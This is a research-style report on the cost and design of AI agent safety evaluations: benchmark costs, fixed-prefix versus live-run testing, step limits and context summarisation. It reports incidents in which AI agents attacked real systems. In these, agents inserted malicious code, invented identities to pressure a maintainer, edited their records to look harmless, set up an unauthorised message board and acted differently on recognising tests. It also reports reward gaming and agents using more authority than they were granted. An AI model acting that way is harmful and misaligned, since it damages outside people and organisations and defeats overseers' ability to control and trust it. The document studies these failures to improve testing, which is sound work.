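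HAL also includes comparisons in which only the scaffold changes, and on CORE-Bench Hard the change had a modest effect on cost. Opus 4.1 cost $412.42 with CORE-Agent and $375.11 with HAL's general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-OSS-120B cost $4.21 and $2.79 with the same two scaffolds. The choice of model affected cost far more here, though two models on one benchmark are too few to show how much scaffolds matter in general.

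The number of tokens a tester lets the model use for reasoning also affects the cost. HAL ran Opus 4.1 on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, using the same scaffold with and without a reasoning allowance of 4,096 tokens. The allowance roughly doubled the cost of a pass, from $385.43 to $779.72. Some testers instead limit the total cost of each run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, stopped any agent that exceeded the limit and counted the run as a failure. This keeps the worst case affordable, but the results then depend partly on the limit.

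### Judges, machines and people

A model judge's fees can be a small fraction of the agent's cost or exceed it. In *PersonaCUABench*, the judges and the models that played the users cost $17 to $26 for each tested model, about 4% of what the agents cost. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, needs far more grading because its checklists contain 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face estimates that one pass through all 20 papers costs about $8,000 in API fees for the agent and $1,320 for grading with the small model o3-mini. With the larger o1 as judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice the agent's fees.

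Some environments also charge for tools. In *Beyond Success Rate*, agents could look up the ownership history of web domains for up to $1.29 per request, 70% of the cost of an average HAL run. The paper's totals leave out servers, data storage and the time human analysts spent reviewing results.

Live runs also need computers to run on. Kapoor and colleagues spread theirs over hundreds of virtual machines (computers created in software) rented from Microsoft's Azure service, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. A full set of runs for *Video2World* takes 1,044 hours of agent time, and scoring takes another 286 hours on a graphics processor.

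Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the job. They also had to repair scaffolds when providers changed their interfaces. They lost the money they had spent on a large set of TAU-bench runs, because they had to discard the results after discovering that the scaffold's instructions contained examples from the test.

A safety benchmark needs tasks in which an agent could plausibly do harm and a way to detect that harm. For *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 tasks by hand, each with a program to check for unsafe outcomes, and used GPT-4o to generate variations, for a total of 356 tasks. They checked every task themselves. The checking programs often needed several revisions because agents behaved unsafely in ways the first version didn't detect.

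Models can take over some of this work. *SecProbe* uses a group of agents to build tasks for about $0.64 each in model fees, less than the budget for a single run on one of them. Elsewhere, people remain a large part of the cost. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested each of seven agents on 750 tasks involving food delivery, shops and travel booking. A model judged each run and two people verified each verdict, for a total of 10,500 human checks. These changed fewer than 5% of the verdicts, so a team with less money could reasonably check only a sample.

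Full multi-step runs have the added cost of keeping the agent away from real systems. Single-call tests avoid this cost because nothing carries out what the model writes. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran each task in a container, and also set up local copies of a file-sharing service, a code-hosting service and a project tracker to prevent an agent from posting harmful content on a public site. In HAL's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which would have charged someone's account if the test had been connected to a real airline.

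In realistic environments, testers also pay for runs that tell them nothing about safety. In 35% to 49% of the OpenAgentSafety tasks, depending on the model, the agent failed before it reached the point where it could have done something unsafe, often because it could not log in or navigate a website. With DeepSeek-R1, which failed this way on 48.9% of tasks, only about 182 of the 356 runs were informative, so each informative run effectively cost almost twice the average price of a run. A fixed-prefix test avoids most of this waste because it can start at the point where the agent could do something unsafe.

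### Whether higher spending buys higher scores

HAL's results give little reason to judge an evaluation by its price. The most expensive model was among those with the best accuracy for their cost on only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Higher reasoning settings also produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties.

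The widest gap appears on GAIA. Opus 4.1 scored 28.48% for $1,306.85 with a scaffold called Open Deep Research. With the reasoning allowance and the general-purpose scaffold, the same model scored 68.48% for $562.24, less than half the cost, according to HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)*. Both the scaffold and the reasoning setting changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

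Extra spending did raise scores in some cases. On AssistantBench, the reasoning allowance that doubled the cost for Opus 4.1 also raised its score from 7.26% to 13.75%. Kapoor and colleagues found that accuracy rose with token use on six of the nine benchmarks. But on CORE-Bench Hard, the allowance raised CORE-Agent's cost by nearly $100 while the score fell from 51.11% to 42.22%. That is a difference of four of the 45 tasks, each run once per setting, and could easily be chance.

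In a safety test, a poor scaffold can make a model look safer than it is, which can do more harm than wasting the budget. If the GAIA tasks had been harmful, a tester who tried Opus 4.1 only with Open Deep Research could have overestimated its safety.

### Who can afford to test

The EvalEval article argues that the price of agent evaluations now limits who can check AI companies' claims. It contends that universities, government AI safety institutes and journalists are limited by money before technical skill. A full PaperBench pass costs about $9,500, so three passes for each of six models would cost more than $150,000. Running HAL's whole set eight times to see how consistent the agents are would cost about $320,000. If only the leading AI companies can pay for reliable results, evaluation takes place mostly inside the companies that built the models, and outside checks become partial or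 disappear.

HAL both supports and weakens this argument. A largely academic team carried out a $40,000 study and published every log. But the money came from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and OpenAI supplied free credits for testing its own models. Companies had also supplied the credits for the commercial models in HELM. An outside evaluation is less independent when it depends on credits from the company under test, even if the company has no say in the results.

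Cost also affects how studies are designed. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, ran each model once, following the earlier benchmark OSWorld. The paper suggests that OSWorld used one run partly because a run could cost thousands of dollars per model.

The argument is much weaker for the cheaper safety tests. Almost any research group can pay $4 to run AgentHarm or $39 to run AgentDojo, and could repeat either many times. Money becomes a barrier when testers want long tasks in realistic environments, where building and isolating the environment may be harder to fund than the tokens.

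Cheap open-weight models do less to make these evaluations affordable. GPT-OSS-120B can run CORE-Bench Hard for $2.79 to $4.21, but it solves only 9% to 11% of the tasks, while Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent solves 51%. A tester can use such a model to find faults in the environment and the judge before paying for expensive runs. But its results aren't evidence of how another model behaves, so testing whether Opus 4.1 is safe still means paying to run Opus 4.1.

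A stronger reply is that prices are falling, although they may fall too late. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Cottier (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. At the slowest rate, the $2,829 GAIA pass would cost about $314 a year later. But a safety test is most useful when a model is new and at its most expensive. Cottier suggested that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, and that without it people would be unprepared when those abilities became cheap and widely available.

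Evaluations have not clearly become cheaper, even though the same model performance costs less. The average run cost $1.84 in HAL in 2025, and $1.60 in *PersonaCUABench* and $4.85 in *Video2World* in 2026. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a price trend, but they are consistent with researchers using cheaper tokens to set longer tasks.

The EvalEval article proposes that everyone who pays for an evaluation publish the full logs in a common format, so that other groups don't have to pay for the same runs again. Ndzomga's study, for example, used results that HAL had already paid for. Outsiders can also apply a new judge to old trajectories, or turn them into stored-record tests, for the cost of processing the text. But when a company releases a new model, the existing logs don't cover it, and someone has to pay for new runs.

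## What a single call can and cannot show about an agent's safety

If single calls could show how an agent behaves during a run, testers could skip most of the live runs that each new model now requires. The argument that they can goes as follows:

1. An agent chooses each unsafe act in one model call.
2. That choice depends only on the text in front of the model.
3. Testers can write the relevant texts in advance.
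4. Therefore, single calls can measure an agent's safety.

A plain request leaves out the tools and history that an agent would have, which is a reason to prefer fixed-prefix tests.

### What single calls do well

A tester can change one detail of a fixed text and see whether the model's choice changes. Anthropic did this when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

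Anthropic then edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from those points. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Fresh live runs could not have isolated these effects, because the models might never have reached the same points again.

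Exact repetition also helps testers avoid mistaking a lucky result for typical behaviour. In a third incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped its attack. A tester who saw only that run might have concluded that the model would reliably stop. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs.

Single calls make large samples affordable because every call can test the decision of interest. In the worked example, 50 calls on the starting text cost about as much as one cached 50-step run. In that run, the payment assistant may spend 49 steps on routine work and face the fraudster's instruction only once, whereas all 50 single calls can test how it responds to that instruction. Using a fixed prefix also puts every model in exactly the same situation.

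### Whether the text decides the choice

Every action in a run comes from one model call. An agent may plan a payment at step 3 and make it at step 20, but the call at step 20 still produces the payment. A tester who knows about an unsafe act can therefore always find the call that produced it.

Language models keep no hidden state between calls, so the same text gives the same probability of an unsafe choice, even though random sampling can make the responses differ. The tester therefore has to reproduce everything the model would have received in a full run, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and any earlier reasoning that the scaffold keeps. The tester must also use the same model version and settings.

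Leaving out context can change the result substantially. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the PyPI incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. This is consistent with the premise, since the copies received different texts, but a model's reaction to a striking excerpt is a poor guide to what it would do mid-run.

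### Who creates the situations

The argument depends most heavily on the claim that testers can write the texts in advance. Let *h* be a history, meaning everything in front of the model when it chooses an action, and let *u*(*h*) be the probability that its next action is unsafe. A fixed-prefix test and a live run then measure

unsafe rate on fixed prefixes = Σ*ₕ* *q*(*h*)·*u*(*h*)

unsafe actions per live run = Σ*ₜ* Σ*ₕ* *pₜ*(*h*)·*u*(*h*)

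Here *q*(*h*) is the share of test items that use history *h*, and *pₜ*(*h*) is the probability that the tested model has reached *h* when it chooses its action at step *t*. The tester picks *q*, but the model's behaviour largely determines *pₜ*.

Suppose two models each pay the fraudster 30% of the time once the poisoned invoice is in front of them. The first opens the invoice in 90% of its runs. The second usually asks the user for the amount and opens the invoice in only 20%. A fixed-prefix test gives both an unsafe rate of 30%, but in live runs the first model pays the fraudster 27% of the time and the second 6%. The error is worse when a model reaches dangerous histories that the tester never thought of, because the test doesn't include them.

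The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across such histories in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

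In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Someone writing prefixes for this challenge would be very unlikely to include a suspicious maintainer or a note from an earlier agent, because those situations arose only from the agents' own actions.

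The 122 runs show that agents can create dangerous situations that experienced testers did not foresee. They are not a sound basis for estimating how often agents do this, because a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained line of activity, and an error in some prompts led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI also cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real.

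Anthropic reports a similar gap in its pre-release testing, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Once a live run has uncovered a case like this, testers can turn the transcript into prefixes and study the decision cheaply, as Anthropic did.

#### Prefixes from real use

Testers can better anticipate the texts a model will encounter by drawing them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next response. They compared its rates of misbehaviour with the rates measured after release. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Testing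 with prompts chosen for their difficulty did so in only seven.

Predicting the size of the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It also forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools whose results depend on outside data. Using conversations from an earlier model caused less error. If the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

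That is good evidence that one model's histories can be used to test another, at least in chat. But a person writes every other message in a chat, which keeps different models' conversations similar. An agent's own actions determine most of its history after the first request, so two agents' histories can differ much more. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also left out conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

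#### Requests with and without a history

An agent's history can greatly change how a model responds to a harmful request. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 38 harmful requests that the open model GPT-OSS-20B refused when asked directly. A second model reworked each request over four rounds, which produced harmful answers to 15 of them (39%). The researchers also used AgentSeer, their tool for breaking a run into individual model calls, to record 29 calls made by a team of six agents that analyse sales for an online shop. They added each of the 15 successful attacks to the end of each recorded history. When added as user messages, the attacks worked 57% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the history.

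Wicaksono and colleagues also took 15 of the 23 requests that had failed and developed new attacks that took the agent's history into account. Some succeeded, and the researchers call the weaknesses they exposed "agentic-only". They conclude that safety must be tested in the complete, working agent environment.

The study shows only that plain requests miss weaknesses that fixed-prefix tests can find. Its attacks on the agent added a message to a recorded history and collected the response, so they were fixed-prefix tests rather than live runs. The term "agentic-only" may also be too strong, because the new attacks had more chances to succeed, with five rounds instead of four and 29 different histories. Many of the successful attacks were unreliable, and their success rate fell by 50–80% when the researchers sent them again.

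A two-model version of *Mind the Gap* tests Gemini 2.0 Flash as well as GPT-OSS-20B. Attacks sent as plain requests succeeded 50% of the time against Gemini and 39% against GPT-OSS-20B. When the attacks arrived as user messages in an agent's history, the rates were 28% and 57%, so the fixed-prefix test ranks the safety of these two models in the opposite order from the plain-request test.

#### Refusals that come late

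A test that looks only at the model's first response misses refusals that come later. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, ran eight models on OASIS, a benchmark of 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks with simulated tools. They recorded whether an agent refused a harmful task before it had done anything or after it had started. They also measured how many of the harmful steps it carried out. Four of the eight models show how widely the results varied:

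| Model | Refused before starting | Refused after starting | Total refused | Harmful steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 76.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 72.3% | 2.1% | 74.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 1.6% | 39.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.2% | 0.8% | 16.0% | 78.9% |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct refuses almost four times as often as GPT-5 in the first response. Over the whole run, the two refuse about equally often, and GPT-5 carries out fewer of the harmful steps. Single-call tests could capture GPT-5's late refusals by using fixed prefixes from later in the task, but a tester would need live runs to learn where those prefixes should end.

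Before the runs, Ma and colleagues also asked the models whether the harmful tasks could cause harm, and the models put the probability above 99%. But Qwen3-32B refused only 16% of these tasks, which is further evidence that a model can recognise a risk and still act unsafely.

A test that chooses a model's tools for it can also make the model look safer than it would be on its own. When Ma and colleagues supplied the correct tool for each step, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's refusal rate rose from 27% to 70%. They think that planning and choosing tools weakens a model's attention to safety. Seeing the right tool for each step may instead have made the purpose of the task more obvious.

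#### Harm without a single unsafe act

Some harm comes from a series of actions that each look acceptable. Suppose the payment assistant may pay up to $1,000 without approval, and it settles a $4,000 bill in five payments of $800. A test that shows the model only one of these payments will find nothing wrong. A tester could write a history with four payments already made and see whether the model makes the fifth. But the tester would have chosen to split the bill, and only a live run can show whether the model would have done so on its own.

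### Excess authority

An agent can also do harm while completing a legitimate task, with no attacker involved. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the most common kind of safety score cannot detect such harm. That score rewards a model for refusing malicious requests and complying with benign ones. It depends only on whether the response *a* is a refusal, ref(*a*), and whether the request was malicious or benign, *y*.

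Suppose two assistants each file an invoice correctly, one with a tool that can change a single folder and the other with a tool that can change the whole account. Both have complied with a benign request, so ref(*a*) and *y* are the same for both, and any score computed from only those two values will also be the same.

Li and Zhao would instead score three properties separately:

- **Competence:** the action accomplishes what the user intended.
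- **Restraint:** the authority that the action uses, auth(*a*), stays within the authority that the user granted, *A*. In symbols, auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*.
- **Resistance:** the agent does not obey a malicious request or a planted instruction.

An action is safe in their sense only if it has all three. An agent that refuses a legitimate task fails on competence, and the assistant with the account-wide tool fails on restraint.

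The proof is sound, but it concerns what the judge records, not how many calls the test uses. A judge that looks only for refusals misses excess authority even in a 50-step run. A single call can reveal excess authority if the judge records the scope of the tool the model chose.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way. In 600 items, the model reads a request and picks one of 20 skills, which are written guides to a type of task and its permitted scope. Each skill has a privilege level from 0 (read-only) to 4 (bulk or administrative control). The model does not see these levels. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of these items, nearly always because they picked a skill with more privilege than the request needed. In another 1,543 items, the model gets a skill and picks the tools to carry it out. The models failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of those.

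The skill results are more convincing than the tool results because the judge compares privilege levels directly. In the tool items, even a harmless tool counts as excess authority if it falls outside the smallest sufficient set. Neither part runs the tools, so the failure rates show what models select but not how much damage would follow.

Li and Zhao also make a stronger claim, that training cannot teach a model to stay within its authority because the text it reads does not contain what the user granted. They cite *FORTIS*, which they wrote with others, as support, but its results fit the claim poorly. In one group of tool items, the skill's guide stated which actions it permitted, but models still exceeded those limits, with a failure rate that reached 96%. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation also suggests that models can take such information into account. One call can test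 whether a model respects limits that are in the text, but if the limits exist only in a company's access rules, the tester has to give them to the judge separately.

### When failure looks like safety

Live runs can also mislead, because an agent that attempts something harmful and fails may get the same score as one that never tried. In AISI's most serious case, a human maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it, so a judge that counted only successful attacks would not have recorded the attempt.

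A failed attempt can look like a refusal. Ma and colleagues found that many models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more often on the tasks that needed the most tool calls than on those that needed the fewest. They call this the "Complexity Paradox" and attribute it to agents giving up on longer tasks they could not manage. This kind of safety may disappear in a more capable version of the model.

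A fixed prefix reduces the problem, since the tester has already done the difficult earlier steps. But the model can still fail to give a usable answer, and the score then depends on how the tester counts that failure. Li, Yu and colleagues count empty and unreadable answers as failures. GPT-5.4 gave such answers on 22.8% of the tool items, and with those included its failure rate was 66.6%, the highest of the ten models. It used excess authority on 43.8% of all the tool items, the lowest rate, but on about 57% of those it gave a usable answer to, the third highest.

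### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. To measure recognition, researchers show a model transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which. They often report the result as AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

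Some evidence suggests that models recognise agent tests more easily than other tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Needham and colleagues that found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for agent transcripts. In the 2026 study itself, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a mixture of chats and agent runs, and each company's newest closed model did better than its predecessors.

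But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found that such comparisons are flawed, because models judge a transcript partly by the style of the model that wrote it. The writing model's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed, when it should have explained none. A gap between chats and agent runs could therefore come partly from differences between the models that produced them.

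The realism of the material seems to matter more than the number of calls. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a careful imitation of Claude Code in which a second model plays the user and makes up the tool results. They ran ordinary coding tasks in it and asked models to tell the transcripts from real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

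The models recognised the transcripts more easily when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research, although the method of imitation was the same. Across these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Here the task itself revealed the test, and the same task could also reveal it in a single call.

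A single-call test can also be hard for a model to recognise as a test if the text is real. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely on replayed ChatGPT conversations as in ordinary use, and far less often than on traditional evaluations.

None of these studies tests a model on the same tasks in both formats, so the effect of the format remains unclear. A simulated run contains more material that could look fake, though, because every invented tool result is another chance for a mistake. Real tools avoid that problem but let the agent do real damage, as AISI discovered.

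Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. In real use they might cause harm less often, because they would know the consequences were real. Or they might wrongly conclude they were in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, and cause harm just as often.

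### The cheapest test for each kind of failure

A single call with a fixed text is enough when the tester already knows which decision to examine, but a live run is needed when the danger comes from the agent's own earlier actions. Mistakes can require either kind of test. A single call can reveal that a model misreads an amount, but the damage also depends on whether the agent later detects the mistake and can undo it.

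| Failure | Example | Cheapest test that can reveal it | What that test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open harmful request | A user asks for a forged invoice | Plain request | Models that start the task and refuse later |
| Planted instruction | The invoice tells the agent to pay a fraudster | Fixed prefix | Whether the agent would have opened the invoice |
| Excess authority | The agent uses account-wide access to file one invoice | Fixed prefix that offers narrow and broad tools, with a judge that records scope | Access that the agent acquires during a run |
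| Gradual drift | The agent splits a bill into payments below the approval limit | Live run, with a judge that reads the whole trajectory | Drift that would begin only after the run ends |
| Damage through error | The agent misreads an amount, overpays and does not notice | Live run, with a check of the final state | Mistakes that happened to do no damage |

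## What a limit on steps leaves out

A live run can reveal gradual drift only if the drift begins before the tester stops the run. The tester chooses the limit, such as 10, 30 or 50 steps, often to control cost, and nothing about the task dictates that number. A different limit can produce a different unsafe rate for the same model.

Evaluators also choose what to limit. A limit on steps gives every model the same number of actions. A limit on tokens runs out sooner for an agent that opens long documents, and a limit on money runs out sooner for a model with higher prices. With a time limit, the result also depends on how quickly the provider and the tools respond. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 102 multi-step evaluations of agent safety and found 17 different units for counting an agent's attempts, from a tool call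 to a minute of elapsed time. Ninety did not state whether the agent knew its limit, even though an agent that knows it has three steps left may act differently from one that expects to continue.

### If every step carries the same risk

Suppose that each step carries the same independent chance *h* of an unsafe act. The chance that all *T* steps are safe is (1 − *h*)ᵀ, so

chance of at least one unsafe act = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

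If *h* is 0.1%, the unsafe rate is 1.0% for 10 steps, 3.0% for 30 and 4.9% for 50. The rate rises with the length of the run even though the model is no more dangerous at step 50 than at step 1. Fifty single calls, which cost about as much as a cached 50-step run, would give the model as many chances to do something unsafe. The case for long runs therefore depends on whether later steps differ from earlier ones.

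The formula also assumes that every run continues to the limit, when many end sooner because the agent finishes or gives up. Bouke's model allows for this. At each step, let *u* be the chance that a run still in progress ends in an unsafe act, *c* the chance that the agent completes the task safely, and *r* the chance that it refuses or asks a person for help. If these chances stay constant,

share of runs unsafe by step *T* = *u*/(*u* + *c* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *u* − *c* − *r*)ᵀ]

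The part in square brackets is the share of runs that have ended by step *T*, and the fraction in front is the share of endings that are unsafe. With *u* at 0.1%, *c* at 5% and *r* at 1%, the unsafe rate is 0.8% at 10 steps and 1.6% at 50. It hardly rises after that because few runs are still going.

If the task is impossible, *c* is zero, and the same agent's unsafe rate reaches 3.9% by step 50 and eventually 9.1%, so a 50-step test would catch fewer than half of the failures. Six of the 22 real incidents that Bouke reviewed involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permitted scope. In one of them, OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board during an evaluation with 898 tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved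 one. That ratio could reflect longer runs, difficulty itself, or both, since a harder task gives an agent more reason to look for help.

### Whether the risk changes during a run

Few studies have run the same scenarios at several lengths. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested 13 models with a simulated user who tries to make an agent break its workplace's rules. Full runs average 14.7 turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. The researchers also tested the models with limits of one, four and eight turns. Five of the models show the range of unsafe rates:

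| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

A one-turn test would have found nothing wrong with the two safest models in the table. For the other three, the unsafe rate rises more slowly than it would if the chance of an unsafe act were the same on every turn. If GPT-4o's chance had stayed at its first-turn level of 5%, 34% of its runs would have been unsafe by turn 8, twice the actual figure. The scenarios probably differ in how easily they lead to unsafe acts, so the riskiest runs tend to become unsafe early, and those that remain are less likely to. The average chance per turn can therefore fall even if no individual run becomes safer.

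Asif and colleagues also followed 16 unsafe runs turn by turn. None became unsafe in the first four turns, and only half had by turn 11. But GPT-4o's unsafe rate by turn 4 was already half its full-run rate, so the 16 runs cannot be typical of that model.

These results, which the researchers call preliminary, partly measure how persistent the attacker is. Most of the attacks are designed to unfold over several turns, and the simulated user adapts to the agent's replies. When the simulated user could not see those replies, GPT-4o's unsafe rate fell from 22% to 11%. The results are therefore weak evidence about how safely an agent behaves when it works alone for 50 steps.

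*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) also uses a simulated attacker and compares limits of four and ten turns on the same 180 scenarios. The unsafe rate was 43.3% with the four-turn limit and 49.4% with the ten-turn limit. If every run had used all its turns, with the same chance of becoming unsafe on each turn, the rate would have risen to about 76%. The rate rose most for "long-horizon instability", where errors build up over several steps. It went from 62.9% to 80.0%, or six more unsafe runs out of 35. The rate for "objective drift", where the agent replaces its original goal, stayed at 62.9%. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe runs, 54.7% had gone wrong within the first two turns.

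Extra turns greatly increased one kind of failure but had little effect on most others. The size of the increase is uncertain because the judge model's labels matched individual human labels only 78.1% of the time.

Models can fail long tasks for reasons other than length. In *LPS-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 570 cases with simulated tools and judged each run as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest safe rate, about 79%. The models did worst when an instruction left out a necessary detail, such as who "the product leads" were in a request to book tickets for them. On average, they handled only 7% of these cases safely, and they usually failed by guessing when they should have asked. An agent can make that mistake at its first step or its twentieth, and safe rates for whole runs do not show which.

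### How a longer history can weaken a rule

Later steps can be riskier partly because the agent's context may no longer include its instructions. When a scaffold summarises a long history, it can leave out a rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by a long run of routine work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After the scaffold summarised the history, the models broke it in 30% of cases, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

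In a further test on GLM-5.1, Chen separated the effect of the missing rule from that of a long history. The model obeyed the rule throughout a long history that the scaffold had not summarised. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen supplied a summary without it, and never when Chen put the rule back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result: agents exceeded their authority in 0% of runs when the summary kept the limits and 87% when it omitted them. Where the rule is stored also matters, as Chen found no increase in violations when it was in the system message, which contains standing instructions that a scaffold normally does not summarise.

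A short test may end before the scaffold summarises the history. According to Chen, some scaffolds do this once the history reaches 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. In the worked example, the history passes 20,000 tokens at step 23, so a 10-step test with that threshold would never produce a summary.

Models can also follow a rule less often as a conversation gets longer, even while the rule is still in the history. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, told models to avoid certain things, such as bullet points, and to include others, such as an incident number. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any conversation length. These formatting rules stand in for safety rules, and nobody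 yet knows whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords would fall at the same rate.

Failures in Gamage's experiments rose with the number of tokens in the history, while the number of turns had almost no effect of its own. An agent that has read three long reports by step 5 may therefore be at greater risk than one that has taken 30 short steps. The direction of the effect also varies between models. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) found that with 200,000 tokens of context, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. Because of this variation, a tester cannot correct the result of a short test with a standard adjustment for length.

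Chen's test used only a prepared history, a summary and one final action, so it was close to a fixed-prefix test and did not need a long live run.

### Abilities that need a longer run

Some harmful tasks take more steps than the limit allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) gave agents different token budgets and measured how many tasks they completed. For about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. If the count includes all re-sent text, the agent in the worked example would use 2.5 million tokens in about 75 steps, 10 million in about 155 and 50 million in about 350. Even with caching, the 350-step run would cost about $29.

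AISI also estimated each model's *80% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon on the cybersecurity tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the most advanced models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

Raising the token limit helped newer models more than older ones, so a low limit understates newer models' ability more and makes progress look slower. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low limit also affects the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. No model could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take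 an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A short limit can therefore make a dangerous ability look absent. AISI had asked the agents to solve these tasks, so the results are evidence about capability, not about willingness to do harm. A short limit can also hide willingness in a safety test, because an agent that needs 150 steps to break into a system will never succeed in 50, however willing it is. Only a judge that records attempts could detect that willingness.

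A larger budget does not help with every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where agents could check their own work, for example by running code.

### Judging an unfinished run

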